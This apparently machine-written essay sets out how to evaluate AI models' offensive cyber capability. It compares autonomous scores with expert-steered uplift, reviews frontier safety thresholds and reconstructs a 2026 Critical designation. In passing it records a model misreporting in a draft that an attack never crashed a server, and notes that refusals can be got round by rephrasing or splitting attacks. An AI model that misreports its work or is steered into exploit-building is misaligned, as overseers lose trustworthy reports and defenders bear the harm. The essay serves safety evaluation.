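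Nobody intervened during the scan, so it would count as autonomous mode. Telling the same tool to "find a serious flaw in Linux" would also count, but would test something quite different. Im doesn't report a run without Lee's observation, so it isn't clear how much difference the observation made. Repeating the scan ten times with it and ten times without it would be a simple way to find out.

The choice of target can matter as much as a hint, and it often depends on experience. On his first day at Calif, Lam Jun Rong found a flaw in radare2, a tool for analysing programs, 66 minutes after installing Claude Code. Lam explains in *Discovering a 0-Day in Zero Day* (2026) that he picked this sort of tool because he used such tools himself and knew that software that reads dozens of file formats tends to have flaws. A test that assigns the target makes this choice for the agent.

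The nginx case shows how testing against a fixed target can hide the value of knowing how victims' servers are usually set up. Claude's first working attack was the most powerful one available, but it depended on settings that few real servers have. The three researchers asked for a weaker attack that needed fewer special settings. They later questioned whether one of the remaining conditions was necessary, and it wasn't. Calif says Claude could test such ideas faster than the researchers, but did not come up with them.

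An autonomous test on a server that happened to have the right settings would have scored Claude's first attack as a complete success. The people working with Claude made the attack work on more of the servers that others run. A test with one server can't measure that improvement, but an evaluator could do so by trying each finished attack on a range of realistic configurations.

The outcome also depended partly on luck. Two of the researchers separately asked Claude whether the weaker attack was possible. Claude told one that it was impossible, but produced a working version for the other on its first attempt. A researcher who saw only the first answer might have dropped the idea. Claude also claimed in a draft that an attack never crashed the server, but when the researchers made it check all 16 possible cases, the server crashed in two.

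XBOW used its researchers more like managers. They split the attack on Chrome into several parallel searches with narrower goals, rather than asking one agent to do it from start to finish, and prepared backups so that they could replace any part that failed. The work took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, and earned a $250,000 reward from Google. Dolan-Gavitt says a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models. But the six days leave out much of the time the company spent learning. It had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full attack on Chrome took two months, as reported in The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

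These accounts are not experiments. Researchers tend to publish the hunts that worked, and here they are judging how much their own work contributed. XBOW also sells AI hacking tools, and Calif worked with Anthropic on the nginx flaw. The accounts largely agree that people mostly chose targets and rejected bad results, but they don't show how often the models would have failed without that help.

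### Checking the model's findings

Heelan had to read all the reports himself, but the model can now do more of the checking. According to InfoQ (2026), Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, says a second AI process often discards findings it can't reproduce, so a person never sees them. If this removed four-fifths of the false reports in Heelan's case, the expert would read about 11 reports for each real flaw instead of 51. At 15 minutes each, that would take less than three hours instead of almost 13.

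But easier searching can also produce more to check. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in Linux, including one that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. He had never found a remotely exploitable Linux flaw before, as he explains in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. He also had several hundred crashes he hadn't had time to examine, and he didn't want to send the developers unchecked reports. A benchmark that counts confirmed flaws would leave out those crashes, though some could be valuable to an expert with a month to examine them.

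### How quickly the need for help is shrinking

In the arithmetic at the start of this section, the expert made little difference once the agent's success rate at each stage rose from 80% to 99%. Something similar is happening on real targets. In April 2026, a researcher at the security company Hacktron spent about 20 hours getting Claude Opus 4.6 out of dead ends while it built an attack on an old version of Chrome. Three months later, the same researcher set a similar task for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which finished an attack on a recent version "with limited nudges", according to Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. The second attack needed much less help, but the tasks weren't identical, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the newer model.

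John McIntosh used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a previously unknown flaw in Windows in 76 minutes. Most of that time went on setting up the tools, and the agent needed only 13 minutes to read the code and find the flaw. He then gave the same task to models that anyone can download. *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that GLM found the flaw unaided and most of the others found it with a little guidance.

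In autonomous mode, most of those downloadable models would have failed, and an evaluator might have seen a big gap between them and GLM. With one small nudge from McIntosh, the gap mostly disappeared. But he already knew where the flaw was by then, so his nudges were probably better than those of an expert who didn't know where it was.

People with little or no expertise can now find some flaws too. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter who can't code, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites use the plugin. Anthropic reports that staff without security training got working exploits from Claude Mythos Preview overnight. On a much larger scale, a $1.2 million OpenAI run built 948 working Linux exploits, at about $1,270 each, according to *OpenAI's upcoming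 AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

So the accounts from early 2026 probably overstate how much help today's models need with the same work. They may still be a fair guide to how much help today's models need with work just beyond what they can do alone. XBOW's researchers spent six days on a full attack on Chrome, a much harder target than most WordPress plugins, and they used a model that could already do a lot on its own.

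### Is the autonomous score a lower bound?

All this seems to suggest that an expert with a model should do at least as well as the model alone, because the expert can always start the agent and let it run without stepping in. If that is right, the autonomous score (A) is a lower bound on the expert-steered score (HA).

The rule holds only if the expert can run the same agent. Evaluators often use a harness they have tuned for the test, a large budget, and a model with its safeguards switched off. An expert with only a chat window and the public version can't let that agent work alone, because they don't have it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the AI security testing company Armadin, said that his company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. An expert who downloaded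 a standard agent would have no reason to expect the same results.

The expert also has to know when to leave the agent alone. Suppose the expert rescues a share r of the tasks that the agent would have failed, and spoils a share s of those it would have solved. Then:

HA = A × (1 − s) + (1 − A) × r

Take an expert who rescues half of the failures and spoils one success in ten:

| Agent alone (A) | Agent with the expert (HA) | Gain from steering |
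|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | +38 points |
| 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| 90% | 86% | −4 points |

The expert is equally good in all three rows, but a stronger agent leaves fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil, so the same habits start to do harm. For this expert, that happens once the agent alone succeeds about 83% of the time. To improve on a 90% agent, an expert has to rescue a share of its failures more than nine times as large as the share of its successes they spoil. People often limited what the model achieved in the live competition described earlier, which suggests that this problem is realistic.

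In a CTF challenge, the expert can let the agent finish, check whether the flag is right, and step in only if it isn't. This can't score lower than the agent alone, as long as the unaided run doesn't use up the expert's time or budget. In a real attack, the unaided attempt might alert the defenders or break the target, and there may be no flag to show whether it worked. The expert then has to decide whether to interrupt while the agent is still running, without knowing how the run would have ended.

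The agent's score alone is therefore a reasonable lower bound on what a careful expert with the same agent could achieve, but not on what the average expert in a trial will achieve. If a trial finds that experts with an agent score lower than the agent alone, the participants may have had a worse agent or interrupted a good one, so the result isn't necessarily a mistake.

Even where the autonomous score is a lower bound on the expert-steered score, the bound is often too loose to be useful. In AutoPenBench, the 2024 agent solved 21% of tasks alone and 64% with a guide, and the first figure would not have been enough to predict the second. An expert can add at most 8 points to an autonomous score of 92%, but a score of zero is consistent with any expert-steered score.

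## How the two kinds of result enter a safety decision

AI companies publish policies that set capability thresholds, the levels at which they apply stricter safeguards to a model. Some thresholds concern how much a model helps people, and others concern what it can do on its own. An evaluator has to know which kind applies before deciding whether to test the model with a human expert, because a model that scores low on its own can still help experts a lot.

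### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

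OpenAI's Critical threshold is plainly about AI acting without people. Its High threshold is harder to classify because removing a bottleneck helps whoever was stuck at it, but both of OpenAI's examples are about automation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the EU, restates the thresholds as tiers. The tier that matches High begins with "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" and then repeats the wording about bottlenecks and automation, so it covers both help to people and action without them.

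OpenAI's High threshold for biology is much clearer than its cyber threshold, which has no control group. A model meets the biology threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold is based on uplift over a stated control group.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI, so uplift here is HA − H in the notation used earlier. Using a fixed baseline keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed, but requires a control group willing to work without AI.

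Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, which may include a cyber threshold. One of the two chemical and biological thresholds would adapt well to hacking. It applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

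| Threshold | Help to people | Action without people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Yes |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Yes | Only where it helps an attacker |
| Anthropic's policy | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

### Judging help to people from tests without people

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch site, objects that the High threshold requires automation, while AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. The words "including by" in the threshold's definition partly answer this, since a model could in principle remove a bottleneck by giving good advice. But the tests matter more than the wording. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had assessed High capability with an internal set of CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of publicly known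 flaws. Both test the model alone, and OpenAI has since retired them because models had solved nearly everything in them.

According to OpenAI's framework, the company releases models more often than it used to, so it needs automated evaluations that keep up, with occasional "deep dives" to check them. The automated tests are proxies, and for each one OpenAI chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal safety group reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deep dive. Company leaders make the final decision.

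A high autonomous score is good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold based on how much it helps small organisations, because an agent that can carry out a whole attack does work they would otherwise have to hire people to do.

A low score from testing an agent without an expert can be misleading. In the previous section's calculations, one agent finished 0.4% of its runs alone and 34% with an expert. An evaluator who saw only the first figure and had a warning score of 10% would have had no reason to investigate further. OpenAI sensibly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but the model's actual ability may be far above that bound.

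Google defines its threshold entirely in terms of uplift, but its framework doesn't commit it to running a study with people. Google uses "early warning evaluations" based on specific attack scenarios, and sets alert levels that may also draw on expert assessments. For new versions of a model, it may run lighter checks that include automated benchmarks.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6 Astra public on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but published no scores. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

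"Cannot rule out" means that Astra might have been that capable, not that anyone had shown it was. Under its governance framework, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule it out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI therefore immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended its monitoring, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet the new security rules.

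Because of these steps, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. (OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but in response to the Hugging Face intrusion.) The same day, the company said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It nevertheless judged Astra by the existing definition of Critical.

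OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and released the model two days later. The table lists the main evidence OpenAI published.

| Evidence | What people did during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known browser flaws | Nothing; automated | 100% |
| Newer set of 20 browser flaws | Nothing; automated | Far more full exploits than Sol; used two zero-days |
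| SRE-Bench, 262 reverse-engineering tasks | Nothing; automated | 99.2% with four attempts each; Sol 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | Nothing; automated | 10 solved; Sol solved 1 |
| OpenAI's browser assessment | Supervised; asked for a second version | Working exploit chain after 29 hours, then 12 more |
| OpenAI's operating-system assessment | Supervised | Working exploit within 12 hours |

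Irregular's outside tests, described earlier, pointed in the same direction.

The perfect score on ExploitBench deserves the least weight. Astra got full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded in running code, and its training data may have included these older flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory. The newer set is much better evidence because OpenAI built it from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

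### Expert-led tests in which experts couldn't lead

The browser and operating-system tests were close to autonomous mode, although OpenAI calls them "expert-led". The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but OpenAI didn't let them share knowledge or ideas, or influence the direction of the research. OpenAI notes that people normally give help like this when they look for vulnerabilities with an agent. It excluded that help to test what the model could do alone.

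That was the right choice for a threshold about action "without human intervention". The browser test still had one human input that affected the result. Astra's first exploit worked after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. The request counts as an intervention, but it included no guidance on how to get past the protections, so it would be fair to count the second stage as a new autonomous run that started with the work from the first.

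The experts' judgement still mattered, because a script that checked only whether the exploit worked would have recorded a success after 29 hours, even though the target was too easy.

The published evidence doesn't fully cover the threshold. Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only two in any detail, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI also gives warning scores for many of its biological tests but none in the text of its cyber section, so an outsider can't tell what result would have kept Astra below Critical. The company says it bases such decisions on an overall judgement of the evidence. The designation still seems reasonable, because wrongly rating a model Critical wastes money and time, while wrongly clearing one could do far more damage. AISI's results on Zero Energy, published three months later, make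 it seem even more reasonable.

None of this evidence measures how much Astra helps people. OpenAI says it considered whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that well-resourced attackers and smaller groups would need for three kinds of catastrophic attack. Those are questions about uplift, but the cyber section of the system card reports no test in which people used Astra.

This gap hardly matters for the rating itself, because Critical is the highest level and a study with people couldn't have raised it. It matters more for the later decision about whether the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. A refusal rate doesn't measure how far a skilled person would get by rephrasing requests for a week, or by splitting an attack into innocent-looking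 pieces. A study in which experts used the public version to attack test targets could have measured that.

### What official guidance asks for

OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its section on risk decisions describes automated evaluations, supported by expert red-teaming (in which specialists probe the model for dangerous behaviour), expert consultations and expensive outside evaluations. An uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model, could count as one of these outside evaluations, but OpenAI doesn't promise one in this document.

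U.S. federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). A benchmark usually tests a model alone. Because the process is classified, the public can't easily check whether the agencies also test models working with a human expert.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques and the stages of the attack. It also suggests looking for bottlenecks where AI could meaningfully help attackers. Finding these bottlenecks is a good way to decide which stage to test with people, and it could make a human study much smaller.

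After the trial described earlier, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND went further, recommending that evaluators make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments. They also want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models might provide.

### Cost and delay

A study large enough to detect an 18-point uplift would need 228 experts. At the rate Lin and colleagues paid, $2,000 for about ten hours, the experts would cost about $456,000, not including the cost of building targets. That is a lot for a university, but cost is a weak reason for the largest developers not to run the study, since OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a single run that produced Linux exploits.

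Delay is a better reason to decide without a trial. RAND's trial began in September 2025, and Aguirre and colleagues published the results on May 28, 2026. Within weeks, RAND's retest with newer models had made them out of date. If OpenAI had started a trial on that timetable when it first suspected that Astra was Critical, the results would have arrived in spring 2027. The company needed an answer within weeks and reached one in 25 days.

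But autonomous tests go out of date quickly too. Constantin quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". Evaluators respond by building new tests, and nobody concludes that they should stop testing models without a human expert.

The delay argument also applies mainly to large trials. The 25 days included 16 full working days, enough for six experts to attempt ten targets each if OpenAI had recruited them and prepared the targets beforehand. A test of that size can't detect a 5-point uplift, but it could show that experts often succeed where the model alone almost always fails. RAND's recommendation makes sense as a call for small, regular studies, with an occasional large trial to check them. Requiring a large trial before every release would be impractical.

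### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer's policy sets one threshold for what an AI can do without people and another for how much it can help skilled attackers. The developer has 60 hardened targets that nobody outside the test team has seen. The results in this example are invented.

The evaluator runs the autonomous tests first, because they are cheap and may settle the question. The agent attempts each target ten times, with its safeguards off and the best available harness. If it met the threshold for acting without people, the developer could apply its strictest safeguards straight away, as OpenAI did. In this case the agent falls short, failing all ten attempts at 25 of the 60 targets.

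The evaluator then assigns the experts to those 25 failures. According to the logs, the agent got through all but one stage on nine of them and got stuck earlier on the other 16. The evaluator also adds five targets that the agent beats reliably, to check whether the experts spoil runs that would have succeeded.

Because the second threshold is about how much the model helps experts, the test needs a group of experts without the model. The evaluator gives the agent to six of twelve experts, chosen at random. Each expert attempts ten targets, one a day, so every target gets two attempts from each group. The work takes two weeks and costs about $240,000 at the rate that Lin and colleagues paid. To measure only what steering adds, the developer could leave out the six experts without the model and halve that cost.

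The agent also needs new runs on the 25 targets. The evaluator chose these targets because the agent had failed ten times on each, and some of those failures were bad luck. An agent with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the evaluator reused the old runs, the agent's score would automatically be zero and the gain from steering would look too large. Each new run should have the same computing budget as one expert's attempt.

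| Successes on the 25 hard targets | Nine it nearly beat | Other 16 | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, new runs | 9 of 90 | 1 of 160 | 10 of 250 (4%) |
| Experts alone | 3 of 18 | 2 of 32 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Experts with the model | 13 of 18 | 7 of 32 | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The gain from steering is 36 percentage points and the uplift is 30. A rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 14 to 46 points, but the uncertainty is greater than that because each expert contributed several attempts and some experts are better than others. On the five easier targets, the experts with the model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the agent alone in 48 of 50 runs. These results show no sign that the experts lowered the success rate much, though a small effect could easily go undetected in ten attempts.

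The developer should conclude that the model hasn't met the threshold for acting without people, but can't rule out that it has met the threshold for helping them. Even the low end of the interval would be a serious gain against hardened targets. With only the autonomous tests, the developer would have seen 25 failures and probably not investigated further.

The nine near misses are also the best places to look for change in the next model. For each new model, the evaluator repeats all the autonomous tests and a small steered set. In a week, four new experts could attempt ten of the hard targets twice with the model. The evaluator can compare their results with the old score for experts alone on those ten targets, since a new model doesn't change what people can do without it. Reusing the old score saves money but gives up the protection of random assignment. The old score also becomes less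 reliable if solutions leak or experts get out of practice at working without AI.

Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At a rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so the small set could reveal a jump to 80% but not a rise to 50%. If the results suggest a big change, or if the agent starts beating many of the hard targets alone, the evaluator should find harder targets and run the full comparison again.

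### Wording the finding

A finding should name the arms that the evaluator ran and admit what the missing ones leave unknown. If the evaluator in this example had tested only the model alone, the finding might read:

> Working alone with safeguards off, the model beat 35 of 60 hardened targets at least once in ten runs. We did not test people using the model, so we do not know how much it would help an attacker.

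With a steered arm but no experts working alone:

> We selected 25 targets that the model had failed to beat in ten runs. Without help, it succeeded in 4% of new runs, compared with 40% of attempts with an expert. We do not know how often these experts would have succeeded without the model.

With all three arms:

> On these 25 targets, experts succeeded in 40% of attempts with the model and 10% without it, an estimated uplift of 30 percentage points (rough 95% interval: 14 to 46). We chose targets that the model had failed to beat, so these figures do not describe its average performance.

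The developer should state its decision separately from the results, because the decision also depends on how much risk the developer will accept. The statement might read: "We cannot rule out that this model substantially helps skilled attackers, so we are applying the safeguards for that threshold." The developer should also say what evidence would change the decision, such as a larger study in which the top of the interval falls below 10 points, so that people outside the company can tell when "cannot rule out" should become a yes or a no.
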